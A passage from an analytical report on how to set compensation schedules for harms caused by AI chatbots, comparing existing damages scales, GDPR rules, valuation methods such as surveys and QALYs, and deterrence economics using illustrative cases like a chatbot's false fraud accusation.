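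Facebook's 2020 settlement with its content moderators tied larger payments to diagnosis. More than 11,000 people had reviewed images of killings and abuse for the company's contractors, and Facebook agreed to a fund of $52 million. Every moderator would receive at least $1,000. A diagnosis such as post-traumatic stress disorder would add $1,500, and several diagnoses together would add up to $6,000. People with a diagnosis could also submit evidence of other injuries and receive up to $50,000.

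The fund held about $4,600 per moderator before legal fees, so it could not have paid the higher sums if most moderators had qualified for them. The settlement bound only the parties to it. Its scale was simple to administer because a doctor's diagnosis determined the payment, but a diagnosis doesn't show how long an illness lasted or how much of it the work caused.

### A false accusation and a leaked conversation

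A chatbot falsely accused Maria Lind of fraud. The accusation had one reader and caused her a week of fear and shame. As an example of a leak, suppose the companion app used by the man with bipolar disorder leaves his conversations on an open web page for eight days. He relapses when he finds out, and his doctor refers him to a psychiatrist. The table shows roughly what each person would receive if a court applied each existing scale to their case.

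| Scale | Lind | The man whose conversations leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Milan | €1,175–€11,750 | No entry, because the conversations are genuine |
| *Gulati* | No entry for a false statement | £219 for eight days at the yearly rate, plus a sum for any article |
| Sweden | Nothing, unless somebody committed a crime | Nothing, unless somebody committed a crime |
| Vento | £1,200–£12,100 | £12,100–£36,400, because of the relapse |
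| Australia | AU$500–AU$8,000, depending on her distress | AU$12,001–AU$20,000 |
| Facebook | $1,000 | $2,500 with one qualifying diagnosis |

The $8,000 that a judge would award Lind in this example falls well within the lowest Milan band. But an accusation of fraud is serious enough for the fourth band, while a single reader and no press coverage belong in the first. The criteria don't say how to weigh these factors, so two judges could reasonably reach €5,000 and €25,000. The criteria also cover only the press and other mass media, and an answer to one user hardly counts as mass communication.

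The gravity of a false statement can be judged in much the same way when an AI makes it, since a made-up murder conviction is worse than a made-up parking fine, whatever the source. For example, ChatGPT falsely described Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, as having murdered two of his sons. The privacy group noyb filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority in 2025.

Audience is harder to measure because each user may see a different answer. A newspaper prints one text, and its circulation can be counted. Suppose 400 people a year ask a chatbot about Lind, and it invents a conviction in 3% of its answers. On average, 12 people a year would read the accusation, but nobody outside the company could tell who they were or whether the actual number was 5 or 20. Lind could estimate the error rate by asking the question 100 times, but those answers should not count towards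 the audience because only she would read them.

The developer's logs may contain the actual number. A schedule could use that number, or an estimate (questions asked multiplied by the error rate) when the developer has deleted the logs or refuses to search them. It should also take into account what the reader was deciding. The Milan group's point about local newspapers applies strongly to Lind, whose only reader decided whether she got a flat.

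Correction could work better for chatbots than for newspapers, because a developer that keeps logs can often write to the accounts that received the false answer, while an editor prints a correction and hopes that the same people see it. But unlike a printed article, a model can generate the false conviction again after the correction. A reduced tariff amount would make sense only if the developer had told the readers and tests showed that the false statement no longer recurred.

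The speaker's fame and intent are hard to apply to AI. A person's fame indicates how widely and convincingly they can spread a story, but a chatbot known to millions of people shows each of them something different. Courts cannot yet assess a model's intent, if it has one. The closest substitute for intent is how the company responded to a complaint, although EU data protection law would restrict that factor too.

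The Australian categories leave out the most useful factor for leaked conversations, the sensitivity of the data, which determines much of the harm and varies enormously between conversations. In August 2025 more than 370,000 conversations with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, turned up in Google searches because the share button had created public pages. Some users had asked for help with a tweet and others about their health. A schedule could grade each log by the most sensitive matter in it, and the GDPR already lists specially protected types of data, including health, religion and sex life. However, somebody would have to read the log to grade it, which would repeat part of the harm.

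Vulnerability should probably count as well. The Milan group's separate scale for patients treated without informed consent compensates them for losing the power to decide, which resembles losing control over data. The scale runs from €1,162 to over €23,246, and one factor is whether age, illness or personal circumstances made the patient vulnerable, as they would many users of companion apps. The 102 judgments behind the scale also show how easily judges converge on round numbers, since 21 of the 35 awards in the third band were for exactly €10,000.

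*Gulati*'s yearly rate suits a company that keeps watching someone, but it doesn't suit a leak, because a stranger can make a permanent copy of something that is on the open web for only eight days. The £219 in the table is plainly too little for a relapse. A schedule would do better to treat the exposure as one event and grade it by what leaked and who could have copied it.

### Whether a national scale would satisfy EU law

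In the EU, the man could claim under Article 82 of the GDPR, which requires full compensation for the harm. Lind probably could too, because the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. The GDPR sets no amounts, and in its 2023 ruling about the Austrian postal service, the EU's Court of Justice left the calculation to national law on two conditions. National rules must treat these claims at least as well as similar domestic ones (equivalence) and must not make compensation excessively difficult to obtain (effectiveness).

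Some of the Court's later rulings are compatible with a scale. In a 2024 case about stolen data belonging to customers of the online broker Scalable Capital, it accepted that a court may award a small sum for harm that is not serious, provided the sum fully compensates for that harm. It also rejected the view that a data breach is by nature less harmful than a bodily injury. A country that paid less for every data harm than for the mildest neck injury would therefore have trouble defending its scale.

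In 2014 the Court accepted Italy's schedule for minor road injuries, but that ruling may not support a binding tariff under the GDPR because it rested on different legislation. The EU's motor insurance directives require drivers to have cover and largely leave each country to decide what victims can recover, whereas the GDPR right to compensation comes from EU law itself. If a binding national tariff paid €1,000 for a leaked conversation and the man proved harm worth €6,000, he would be left €5,000 short of full compensation.

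A tariff has a much better chance of surviving a legal challenge if claimants can exceed it by proving a larger loss. The Swedish register case worked roughly like this, with a standard payment for everyone and a larger award for those who went to court. Smaller losses would still be a problem. If the company proved that the harm was worth only €200, a payment of €1,000 would look like a penalty, which Article 82 rules out. A government could reply that €1,000 is its best estimate of something nobody can measure exactly. That would be more convincing if the amounts came from a large sample of judgments, as in Milan.

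The existing scales would also need changes before a European country could borrow them. Milan's factor for intent would have to be removed, because judges must ignore the degree of fault under Article 82. A correction could lower the amount only to the extent that it repaired the harm, since the Court held in October 2024 that an apology can be sufficient compensation if it makes good the whole damage, but the wrongdoer's attitude cannot justify paying less than the harm. Australia's category 0 would also be a problem, because EU law treats a proven loss of control as damage in itself. People who showed that their names were in the spreadsheet could probably claim something without describing their distress. The base payment that the Australian tribunal refused has a better legal basis in Europe, although Germany's Federal Court suggested about €100 for the Facebook leak, far less than the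 AU$10,000 the detainees had requested.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on a national schedule for Article 82 claims. The safest schedule would probably set ranges, let both sides prove a different loss, and require judges to explain any departure. The equivalence condition also means that a country that lets judges assess the harm freely when a newspaper exposes someone's private life could not easily hold the victims of a chatbot leak to a fixed table.

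## How to put a value on harm that has no market price

The usual way to price harm without physical injury is to average what courts have awarded in the past. The Milan working group set its defamation bands by studying 89 judgments, and Australia's privacy commissioner built six categories around a handful of earlier awards. Economists also ask people what they would pay to avoid a harm, or measure lost health in years and put a price on each year. Courts can instead judge what a reasonable person in the victim's position would have felt. Each method needs different data, and the amounts for the same harm can differ greatly.

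### Averaging past awards

A drafter can average past awards by collecting judgments about similar harms, grouping them by severity, adjusting the amounts for inflation and taking the median award in each group. The German suits over Meta's tracking software fit this method well. Eighteen awards that appeal courts had made by mid-November 2026 have a median of €1,500 and a mean of about €1,340. Without Dresden's five awards, each €1,500, the median drops to €1,250, so one court that decides cases early and consistently can shift the figure for the whole country.

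Published awards also leave out most disputes. Companies often settle on confidential terms, as Character.AI did with the families who sued it. American jury verdict reports tend to feature large awards and often omit cases that the defendant won, as Finley (2004) points out in *The Hidden Victims of Tort Reform*, so a drafter who averaged the reported awards would set the amounts too high. An average also repeats the courts' mistakes, so if they have undervalued distress for decades, the schedule will too.

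The EU's equivalence condition gives European countries a legal reason to stay close to past awards, but for false statements by chatbots there are almost no awards to average.

### Asking people what they would pay

Economists infer the value of a harm from what people would give up to avoid it. Visscher and Karapanou (2015), in *Non-pecuniary losses in the economic analysis of torts*, give the example of people who would each pay €100 to cut their risk of some injury by one in a thousand. A thousand of them would together pay €100,000 to prevent one injury on average, so the injurer should pay €100,000 when it happens. In general:

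value of the harm = payment ÷ reduction in risk

Suppose a survey found that people would pay $8 a year to remove a one-in-a-thousand yearly risk that a chatbot would falsely accuse them of a crime. Dividing $8 by that risk gives a tariff of $8,000 for a false accusation. But many people offer nearly the same sum to remove a much smaller risk. If they also offered $8 to remove a one-in-ten-thousand risk, the tariff would be $80,000.

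People's real choices are better evidence of what they value than their survey answers. Economists compare wages in safe and dangerous jobs to find how much extra pay workers want for a higher risk of death, and by 2013 one estimate put the value of preventing one death in the United States at about $9 million. Comparable choices are scarce for privacy or a good reputation because people rarely buy them separately. Estimates of what Americans would pay to be free of telemarketing calls run from a few cents to just over $30, according to *What Is Privacy Worth?* (Acquisti, John and Loewenstein, 2013).

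### Why privacy has two prices

Acquisti and his colleagues tested whether people put a stable value on privacy. At a shopping mall near Pittsburgh, 349 women filled in a survey in return for a gift card. Apart from a control group, all of them could end up with either a $10 card that kept their purchases anonymous or a $12 card that linked the purchases to their names, and only the way these options were presented varied.

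| How the researchers presented the choice | Share who took the anonymous card |
|---|---|
| Shopper already held the anonymous $10 card | 52.1% |
| Free choice, anonymous card described first | 42.2% |
| Free choice, named card described first | 26.7% |
| Shopper already held the named $12 card | 9.7% |

Shoppers who started with anonymity were five times as likely to choose it as those who would have had to pay $2 for it. If every shopper valued anonymity at either nothing or $2, the average value was $1.04 in the first group and $0.19 in the second. The first average is about 5.5 times the second, well above the average ratio of 2.9 that earlier research found for ordinary goods. The two-value assumption is crude, since a shopper who refused $2 might also have refused $200.

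For *How Much Is Data Privacy Worth?*, Winegar and Sunstein (2019) surveyed 2,416 Americans. The median respondent would pay $5 a month to keep personal data private but wanted $80 to allow access to it. Respondents asked for more when reminded that the data included health information than when reminded that it included demographic information.

If both prices are monthly, the survey would justify anything from $330 to $5,280 for Meta's tracking over the 66 months from May 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to November 2023. Every German appeal award, from €500 to €3,000, falls within that range, so a court cannot use the survey to choose among them.

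One legal argument for the higher price is that the neighbour whose alcoholism treatment a chatbot revealed already had a right to control that information, so he resembles a shopper who started with the anonymous card. But people who name a selling price in a survey can name any sum and never have to turn down the money. The lower price has a more worrying flaw. Acquisti and his colleagues describe a circle in which people who feel they have little privacy value it less and give away more of it. A schedule based on what such people would pay would become cheaper for companies as they collected more data.

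In *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) had 1,999 American users choose six times between two hypothetical subscription plans for an AI assistant, or neither. The plans differed in price, in whether staff could review conversations, in whether the company trained its models on them, and in whether answers contained sponsored content. Removing human review made a plan more attractive by as much as cutting its price by $11.20 a month. Avoiding sponsored answers was worth $6.46 a month, and keeping conversations out of training was worth $2.97. These values rose with the sensitivity of the task.

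Nobody in Zou's experiment actually paid, and the amounts are buying prices, which tend to be low. The ranking may be more useful to a drafter than the amounts. It suggests that a schedule should pay several times as much when a person reads a private conversation as when a company trains a model on it.

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), a survey of 300 American ChatGPT users, most respondents refused to give a chatbot access to data such as emails or search history, even in return for a subscription worth $200 a month. Nearly half had nevertheless discussed their health with ChatGPT. Some of those who refused probably did so on principle, and a drafter can't derive a compensation amount from their answers.

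What people know about a risk also affects the price they put on harm. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026) offered 610 people an AI shopping assistant that earned them extra money but might leak their data to a pricing algorithm, which would give them a worse deal. Others faced a random surcharge of the same size instead of a leak. When participants knew the chance of a loss was 30%, about half used the assistant in both groups. When they knew only that the chance was between 10% and 50%, those who faced a leak used it less.

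So when people knew the odds, the leak seemed to bother them only because of the money. The data were not very sensitive, such as age and income range, and went only to an algorithm, so the experiment is weak evidence about a leaked psychiatric history. But users of real chatbots rarely know the odds of a leak, so if a survey asks them to value privacy, their answers will combine dislike of the harm with dislike of uncertainty.

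### Converting illness into healthy years

To express an illness in QALYs, researchers need to know how much it lowers quality of life and how long it lasts. They usually measure quality of life by asking people to make trade-offs. Someone who considers 40 years with a condition as good as 30 years in perfect health gives the condition a weight of 30/40, or 0.75. Researchers can also ask about an imaginary treatment that brings either perfect health or death. Someone who would accept it only if the chance of perfect health were at least 70% gives the condition a weight of 0.7. A common questionnaire, the EQ-5D, instead asks patients about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression, and researchers convert the answers into a weight.

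The Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that compares illnesses, puts the loss from moderate depression at 0.396 of full health. Its researchers asked members of the public which of two described people was healthier, so a questionnaire for patients might produce a different figure. The UK Treasury's guidance for government economists has valued a QALY at £70,000, in 2020–21 prices. An entry for six months of moderate depression would therefore be:

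0.396 × 0.5 years × £70,000 = £13,860

Inflation since then would raise it to around £17,000. The value of a QALY matters even more, but Visscher and Karapanou reviewed the estimates and found no agreement.

| Basis for the value | Value of one QALY | Six months of moderate depression |
|---|---|---|
| Spending limit for treatments in England's health service, 2013 | £20,000–£30,000 | £3,960–£5,940 |
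| Working figure of Visscher and Karapanou | €50,000 | €9,900 |
| Survey in ten European countries | Up to €69,000 | Up to €13,662 |
| UK Treasury | £70,000 | £13,860 |
| Median of estimates based on the value of preventing a death | €304,000 | €60,192 |

Visscher and Karapanou reject spending limits as a basis for damages because those limits reflect what a health budget can afford. The amount also depends on the diagnosis. At the Treasury's value, it is £5,075 for mild depression, which the project weights at 0.145, and £23,030 for severe depression, weighted at 0.658.

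A schedule should count only the additional loss for somebody who was already ill. If the man with bipolar disorder would have lived with a loss of 0.1 anyway, and the relapse raised it to 0.396 for six months, the harm would be valued at 0.296 × 0.5 × £70,000, or £10,360.

Actual awards for a similar illness vary just as widely. Spain's daily payments would come to €9,360, which happens to be close to the €9,900 in the table. The 2024 edition of the guidelines that English judges use for psychiatric injury gives roughly £1,900 to £7,200 for less severe cases and £7,200 to £23,300 for moderate ones. A judge could place a depression that cleared up within six months in either group.

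The British state scheme for victims of violent crime pays £1,000 for a disabling mental illness that lasts between six and 28 weeks. The same government values six months of depression at £13,860 when it decides whether a policy is worth its cost, but at £1,000 when it compensates a victim. The lower payment may be justified because the scheme spends taxpayers' money on injuries that somebody else caused, but that reason does not apply to a developer that caused the illness.

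Karapanou and Visscher (2010), in *Towards a Better Assessment of Pain and Suffering Damages*, compared QALY-based amounts with European awards for physical injuries and concluded that courts pay too little. In one of their later examples, a 54-year-old Dutch woman received €49,937 for losing a leg, when their method would have given her between €246,000 and €297,000. Their evidence on eyes is less consistent, since the method gives about €77,500 for losing one eye at 43, while a Dutch victim received about €18,000 and an Italian victim €156,000.

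The method doesn't work for the false accusation against Maria Lind. Even if she had rated her week of fear as no better than being dead, it would be worth only 7/365 of £70,000, or about £1,340, far less than the $8,000 a judge would award in that example. The EQ-5D has a question about anxiety but none about reputation or privacy, so the neighbour's exposure would count only if it made him ill.

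### How governments price the emotional harm of crime

Governments put a price on emotional harm when they decide how much to spend on preventing crime. The British Home Office's 2018 estimates begin with a national survey in which victims report reactions such as fear, anxiety or depression. For each reaction, officials multiply the share of victims who have it by how much it reduces quality of life, how long it lasts and the value of a healthy year, then add the results. They put the average physical and emotional harm at about £24,400 for a rape and about £3,700 for other sexual offences. In 2010, American researchers used jury awards to estimate the comparable cost of a rape or sexual assault at about $200,000.

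The Home Office list has no separate entry for sharing or faking intimate images, but a drafter could follow the same steps. If 40% of the people shown in faked sexual images suffered six months of moderate depression and the others did not fall ill, the average loss would be 0.4 × £13,860, or £5,544. A developer that paid this sum to every victim would pay the right total for the illness. Visscher and Karapanou accept averages because damages that are correct on average give firms the right incentive. But the victims who fell ill would receive only 40% of what they had lost, and the calculation puts no value on humiliation that does not cause illness.

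### What a reasonable person would feel

A judge can avoid measuring each victim's feelings by asking how an ordinary person would have reacted to the same event. The judge then looks for a harm of similar gravity that courts already compensate and awards a similar sum. Cofone (2025), in *AI, Privacy, and the Politics of Accountability Part 2*, recommends this method for privacy harms in common law countries such as England. The judge could compare a privacy harm to assault or to other cases of emotional distress, for which some courts have awarded as much as $100,000.

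For continental Europe, Cofone suggests treating the exploitation of personal data as an injury to dignity. The European Court of Human Rights has awarded compensation for non-material harm in about two-thirds of the cases in which it found that a state had violated somebody's privacy, and the average award was €16,000.

The amount depends almost entirely on the choice of comparison. Germany's Federal Court suggested about €100 for the leak of Facebook data, and the human rights average is 160 times higher. A judge could use either to value the exposure of the neighbour's treatment. Cofone also holds that people lose some privacy under any surveillance but suffer harm only when it exploits them. On that view, the judge must first decide which practices are exploitative. EU courts skip that step when they accept a proven loss of control as damage in itself.

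An ordinary person is also healthier than some victims. Most users would not relapse if a chatbot agreed with their suspicions, so a schedule based on ordinary reactions would pay the man with bipolar disorder too little. A higher band for people the developer knew, or should have known, were vulnerable would partly correct this.

The method's main advantage is that victims need no evidence of distress, whereas the detainees in Australia had to describe their own suffering. Researchers could also make it less dependent on one judge. In the Texas experiments on punitive damages, people agreed far more on how bad a wrong was than on how much money to award. A drafter could therefore ask several hundred people to rank descriptions of AI harms and take the amounts from another source, for instance by fixing six months of depression at £13,860 and setting the other harms above or below it according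 to rank.

### Reputation

Apart from past awards, there is very little evidence on the value of reputation. In a 2006 experiment, Paul Resnick and his colleagues sold matched lots of old postcards on eBay and found that buyers paid about 8% more to a well-established seller than to new ones. The experiment measured the value of commercial reputation, but a business can usually prove lost sales in court without a schedule.

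In 2018, Andrew Vonasch and his colleagues studied a harm closer to Lind's. They threatened to publicize evidence that participants were racist, and 63% endured physical pain to prevent it. People evidently care a great deal about what others think of them, but the experiment did not put a price on this. A useful survey would ask people what they would pay to stop a false accusation from reaching one stranger, their employer, or everybody who asks a chatbot about them. No such survey appears to exist for AI.

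### Whether the sum should insure victims or deter developers

Even if the harm could be measured perfectly, people would still disagree about what the payment is for. People buy insurance because a loss makes them poorer, so each remaining euro matters more to them. Paying premiums moves money from good times to bad times, when it is worth more. Fear or shame does not in itself make anyone poorer. If it also leaves the usefulness of an extra euro unchanged, moving money to the bad times brings no benefit, and a sensible person would not buy insurance against it.

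Philip Cook and Daniel Graham developed this argument in *The Demand for Insurance and Protection* (1977). They asked what ransom a person would pay to avoid losing something irreplaceable. If people would pay a higher ransom when they are richer, they will not fully insure the thing, even at a fair premium. They concluded that fully compensating such losses is inefficient, which supports the complaint that liability makes customers pay for insurance they don't want.

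Deterrence theory, which Visscher and Karapanou call prevention theory, focuses on the developer's incentives. A company that pays only for financial losses has no financial reason to prevent Lind's harm, because she lost no money. To take the right amount of care, the company must have to pay for the whole loss, including any part the victim would not have insured against.

Visscher and Karapanou try to reconcile the two theories by separating insurance from prevention. People who would refuse to insure against a harm may still pay a lot to avoid it. In one of their examples, a person would pay €5,000 to avoid a non-financial harm but would need about €7,000 afterwards to restore their original well-being, because extra money matters less to people who have more. The numbers fit somebody who has €17,500 and whose well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth. For that person, the harm is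 as bad as a fall in wealth from €17,500 to €12,500, a factor of 1.4, and making up for it takes a rise by the same factor, to €24,500.

One proposal would set damages at €5,000, because €7,000 would make firms spend more on prevention than potential victims think it is worth. Courts traditionally aim to restore the victim, which points to €7,000. A European schedule would have to resolve this conflict, since Article 82 of the GDPR requires full compensation.

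Others reject the premise that money is no more useful after such a harm. Steven Croley and Jon Hanson compare the question to choosing which of two friends should get a spare opera ticket. The friend who loves opera may enjoy it more, but the friend going through a bad time may gain more from an evening out. They also note that drivers already buy cover for pain and suffering as part of uninsured motorist insurance. Ellen Pryor adds that much of the research relies on healthy people's guesses about what money would mean to them after an injury.

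Another proposal is to separate what the developer pays from what the victim receives. The developer would pay for the whole harm, the victim would receive only the amount a sensible person would have insured for, and the state would keep the difference. Visscher and Karapanou object that customers would then pay higher prices and get little cover in return.

For AI harms, how well insurance theory applies depends largely on whether the victim is a customer. It applies to some extent to the man with bipolar disorder, whose subscription fee might include the cost of his own cover, but much less to Lind and the neighbour, who never bought the product. If a schedule paid them less on insurance grounds, the saving would go to the developer and its customers.

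### Who loses when the amounts are low

California capped non-economic damages in medical malpractice cases at $250,000 in 1975 and did not raise the limit until 2023. Finley studied 131 verdicts from 1992 to 2002 in which juries awarded adults more than the cap for injuries that either sex can suffer.

| | Women (67) | Men (64) |
|---|---|---|
| Non-economic share of the average award | 78% | 48% |
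| Median award before the cap | $879,892 | $937,250 |
| Median award after the cap | $377,700 | $643,894 |
| Reduction in the median | 57% | 31% |

After California's cap on non-economic damages was applied, the median award for women fell from 94% of the men's median to 59%, because men received much more for financial losses, which the cap did not limit. In eight cases in which a baby or child had died, almost 98% of the average award was non-economic, and the cap cut the average by 80%. California lawyers were reportedly reluctant to take such cases. In the Florida negligence suits over sexual assault that Finley examined, 92% of the average award to women was non-economic.

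The samples are small, and Finley chose only verdicts above the cap, so the figures do not show what happened to the typical patient. Finley had also been an expert witness in challenges to such caps, and an endowment linked to a trial lawyers' association helped pay for the research. *The Demographics of Tort Reform* (2011), a later study of several legal reforms together, similarly found that women, children and the elderly benefited less than men and middle-aged people did, and that the reforms may even have harmed these groups.

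A schedule for AI harms could produce the same inequality if it paid little for distress and left financial losses to the courts. Suppose somebody uses an AI tool to make sexual images of a consultant and a student. The consultant loses a £40,000 contract and can sue for that loss on top of receiving the scheduled sum. The student loses no income, so she receives only the scheduled sum, whether the drafters set it at £1,000 or £13,860.

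## How the amount changes a developer's precautions

A developer that pays every claimant the value of the harm will still take too little care if most victims never claim, because its expected liability per incident is far below the harm. A schedule can correct this by setting the tariff well above the harm, but the victims who do claim then receive far more than they lost, and developers may make their systems refuse useful questions.

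### When a precaution pays for itself

A developer that wants to keep its costs down will add a precaution when

cost of the precaution < incidents avoided × tariff amount × claim rate.

Society gains from the precaution when

cost of the precaution < incidents avoided × harm per incident.

The two conditions match if the tariff amount multiplied by the claim rate equals the harm, so

right tariff amount = harm ÷ claim rate.

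If only one victim in four collects, the amount should be four times the harm. Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, calls this the multiplier principle and traces it to the penal reformers Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, apply it to the extra damages that American courts award on top of compensation. They argue that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily add these damages only when the wrongdoer had a significant chance of escaping liability. American law instead emphasizes how reprehensible the conduct was and how rich the defendant is.

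Suppose a model makes 200 false and damaging statements about people each year. Each statement does €10,000 of harm, and 5% of them lead to a payment. A fact check that costs €0.9 million a year would cut the number of statements to 80. Also making the model refuse all questions about named people would cut it to 20, at a further cost of €3 million.

The fact check prevents 120 incidents, or €1.2 million of harm, so it is worth having. The refusals prevent another 60 incidents but are not worth having, because they cost five times the €0.6 million of harm they prevent. The table shows how much the developer would spend each year on precautions and payments combined under strict liability, in millions of euros.

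| Tariff amount | No precaution | Fact check | Fact check and refusals | Cheapest for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10,000 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 3.91 | No precaution |
| €150,000 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 4.05 | Fact check, just |
| €200,000 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 4.10 | Fact check |
| €1,000,000 | 10.00 | 4.90 | 4.90 | Both, just |

If compensation is set at €10,000, the true value of the harm, the developer expects to pay €500 per incident. The fact check would save only €60,000 in payments, so the developer takes no precautions. The formula gives €10,000 ÷ 0.05, or €200,000, and at that amount the developer's costs equal the costs to society. Any amount from €150,000 up to just under €1 million leads to the same decision as €200,000.

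At €200,000, the developer would add only the fact check for any claim rate between 3.75% and 25%. That range is useful because nobody knows claim rates precisely. A drafter can count the payments but has to estimate the number of incidents, for example by asking the model about a random sample of people and checking the answers. A real developer would have many more precautions available, some of them close to breaking even, so an error in the claim rate would probably matter more.

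A high tariff amount also encourages precautions only if the developer can pay it. A start-up with €500,000 in assets cannot lose more than that in court, so no tariff amount would lead it to spend €0.9 million on a fact check unless it had to carry insurance.

### When the claim rate does not stay still

The formula assumes that the claim rate stays the same whatever the developer does. Craswell illustrates the importance of this assumption with a firm that runs a 1% risk of a toxic leak. The leak would do $6 million of damage, or $5 million if the firm altered its plant, so the alteration reduces the expected harm by $10,000. If the firm has a 25% chance of having to pay either way, the alteration reduces its expected liability by only $2,500, and a multiplier of four raises that saving to $10,000.

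If the alteration also cuts the firm's chance of having to pay to 10%, perhaps because courts are more lenient with firms that make an effort, it saves the firm exactly $10,000 without a multiplier. If the chance fell to 5%, even ordinary compensation would be too high, and the firm should pay 80% of the harm.

The same could happen with the fact check. It would probably catch crude inventions, such as a false murder conviction, and miss plausible mistakes that victims are less likely to discover. If the claim rate fell from 5% to 3%, the tariff amount that gives the developer the right incentive would be about €158,000 instead of €200,000.

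Some good conduct increases a developer's payments. A developer that searches its logs and writes to the people its model has defamed will receive more claims. Suppose the developer with the fact check did this and half of its 80 victims collected. At €200,000 each, its yearly payments would rise from €0.8 million to €8 million, which would discourage developers from coming forward. A schedule could fix this by setting a lower amount for incidents that the developer reports itself. At €20,000 each, the 40 payments would cost the same €0.8 million as the original four. Ten times as many people would be paid, and each would receive a sum much closer to their loss. An amount slightly below €20,000 would give the developer a financial reason to report.

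A higher tariff also raises the claim rate, because more victims find it worth claiming. If 10% of victims claimed at €100,000, expected liability would already be €10,000 per incident, and €200,000 would be too much. So a drafter who measured the claim rate under a low tariff and then applied the formula would set the new amount too high. The practical answer is probably to raise the amount in steps and count the claims after each one.

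### If only careless developers pay

Under strict liability, each increase in the tariff amount gives the developer a stronger reason to prevent more incidents. Suppose instead that a fault rule treats a developer as careless only if it has no fact check, and that the check costs €0.9 million a year. Installing the check would spare the developer an expected ten claims a year, so it saves money once the tariff exceeds €90,000 per claim. Under strict liability, the tariff must exceed €150,000, because the developer still pays for some of the remaining incidents after installing the check.

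A fault rule also removes the danger of setting the amount too high. A developer with the check owes nothing whether the amount is €100,000 or €10 million, so it has no reason to add the refusals. As Craswell notes, this depends on courts applying the standard without error. If they wrongly held the careful developer liable in one claim out of five, adding the refusals would start to save it money at €5 million. That is five times the level under strict liability, so a badly chosen amount matters much less under a fault rule.

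A fault rule has serious disadvantages, though. Each year 80 people would suffer €10,000 of harm with no claim against anyone. Courts would also have to know which precautions a careful developer takes, in a field where methods change within months and the developer knows far more than the judge. And a careful developer would ignore the remaining harm when deciding whether to offer the product. If the chatbot earned €500,000 a year after the cost of the fact check, a developer would launch it under a fault rule despite the €800,000 of harm, but not under strict liability at €200,000.

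In *Restraining ChatGPT*, Sarel evaluates the EU's proposals for AI partly by how much each side can do to prevent harm and how much of the risky activity the developer chooses to carry on. Sarel warns that tying liability to regulatory duties can lead companies to comply excessively just to avoid being sued. The invented victims in this report differ in how much they could have done to prevent their harm. Maria Lind, whom a chatbot falsely accused of fraud, could have done nothing, which favours strict liability. Users who work to defeat a chatbot's safeguards could have prevented some of their harm, so a schedule could reduce their payments.

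### Paying the victim less than the developer pays

With a tariff amount of €200,000 and the fact check in place, 80 people a year would lose €10,000 each. Four of them would receive €200,000, and the other 76 would receive nothing. The developer would have the right incentives, but the compensation would be close to a lottery, and Article 82 of the GDPR would not allow it. Large sums would also give people more reason to provoke false statements on purpose.

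*Decoupling Liability* (Polinsky and Che, 1991) analyses a solution in which the defendant pays a different amount from what the victim receives, and the state keeps or supplies the difference. In the example, the developer would pay €200,000 for each successful claim, the victim would receive €10,000, and the treasury would keep €190,000.

Polinsky and Che reason that victims sue if the award exceeds their legal costs, so a lower award means fewer lawsuits. For example, if 5% of victims claim when the award is €10,000 and 4% claim when it is €5,000, raising the developer's payment from €200,000 to €250,000 as the award falls would keep its expected liability at €10,000 per incident. The developer would take the same precautions, and there would be a fifth fewer claims to process. The award can be lowered and the payment raised again until the payment reaches the limit set by the developer's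 wealth or public ideas of fairness, so Polinsky and Che conclude that the payment should be as high as possible.

For small losses, the victim should receive less than the defendant pays, because lawsuits cost more than they achieve. For very large losses, the victim should receive more than the defendant pays, with the state paying the difference, because society then gains from more lawsuits. Polinsky and Che acknowledge that such a subsidy would encourage people to fabricate harm.

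The model adds up the cost of care, the harm and the legal costs. Payments to victims cancel out because one person's gain is another's loss, so the total doesn't depend on whether anybody is compensated. In the example with the lower award, fewer people receive anything, and each receives half as much. A legislature that wanted a schedule mainly for compensation could not treat payments as cancelling out, but it could still keep the victim's award at €10,000 and collect the rest from the developer.

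Private settlements could undermine the arrangement. A developer facing a €200,000 payment would rather pay the victim €50,000 to drop the claim. She would receive five times her award, the developer would save €150,000, and the state would get nothing. In Polinsky and Che's main model, settlements do not weaken the incentive to take care, because the victim makes a single take-it-or-leave-it demand and can ask for as much as a trial would cost the defendant. If the defendant makes the offer instead, settlements are lower and the defendant takes less care. The second version is much closer to a dispute between someone like Lind and a large company. The state would therefore have to require developers to report settlements and charge its share on those as well.

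Choi and Sanchirico (2002), in *Should Plaintiffs Win What Defendants Lose?*, dispute Polinsky and Che's main result by considering how each side's spending on a lawsuit changes with the stakes. In the example, the developer would have €200,000 at stake and the victim €10,000, so the developer could afford to spend many times as much on lawyers. A schedule partly reduces this problem because nobody has to argue about the amount, but the two sides can still fight over whether the statement was false and who read it.

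Some American states already divided awards in this way when Polinsky and Che wrote. Plaintiffs kept 67% of punitive damages in Colorado, 40% in Florida and, in some cases, 25% in Iowa, and the rest went to the state or a public fund. In the EU, the state's share would probably have to be a regulator's penalty. A regulator could also avoid relying on claims. If it sampled the model's answers and estimated 200 false statements a year, it could charge the developer €10,000 for each, minus whatever victims had already received. As long as the estimate was good, the developer would then pay for the full harm, with no multiplier and no windfalls.

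### What fixed payments did to flight delays

Since 2005, airlines have owed passengers a fixed sum of €250 to €600 when a flight covered by EU law arrives at least three hours late. The sum depends on the route and the length of the delay, and it can exceed the ticket price. Airlines are exempt only if they prove that extraordinary circumstances caused the delay. The scheme is one of the closest existing parallels to a schedule for AI harms, because it pays a standard amount for a loss that is mostly inconvenience.

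The EU's flight compensation law covers every flight that leaves the EU, but on flights into the EU it covers only European airlines. From New York to Paris, for example, it applies to Air France but not to Delta, while from Paris to New York it applies to both. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2018), in *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality*, used this difference to isolate the effect of the law. They compared flights on the 15 busiest routes between the EU and other countries, and on some routes the law doesn't cover, from November 2016 to July 2017. After allowing for differences between airlines, routes and times, they found that flights covered by the law left 4.92 minutes earlier on average and arrived 3.90 minutes earlier. The average departure delay on international routes was about ten minutes.

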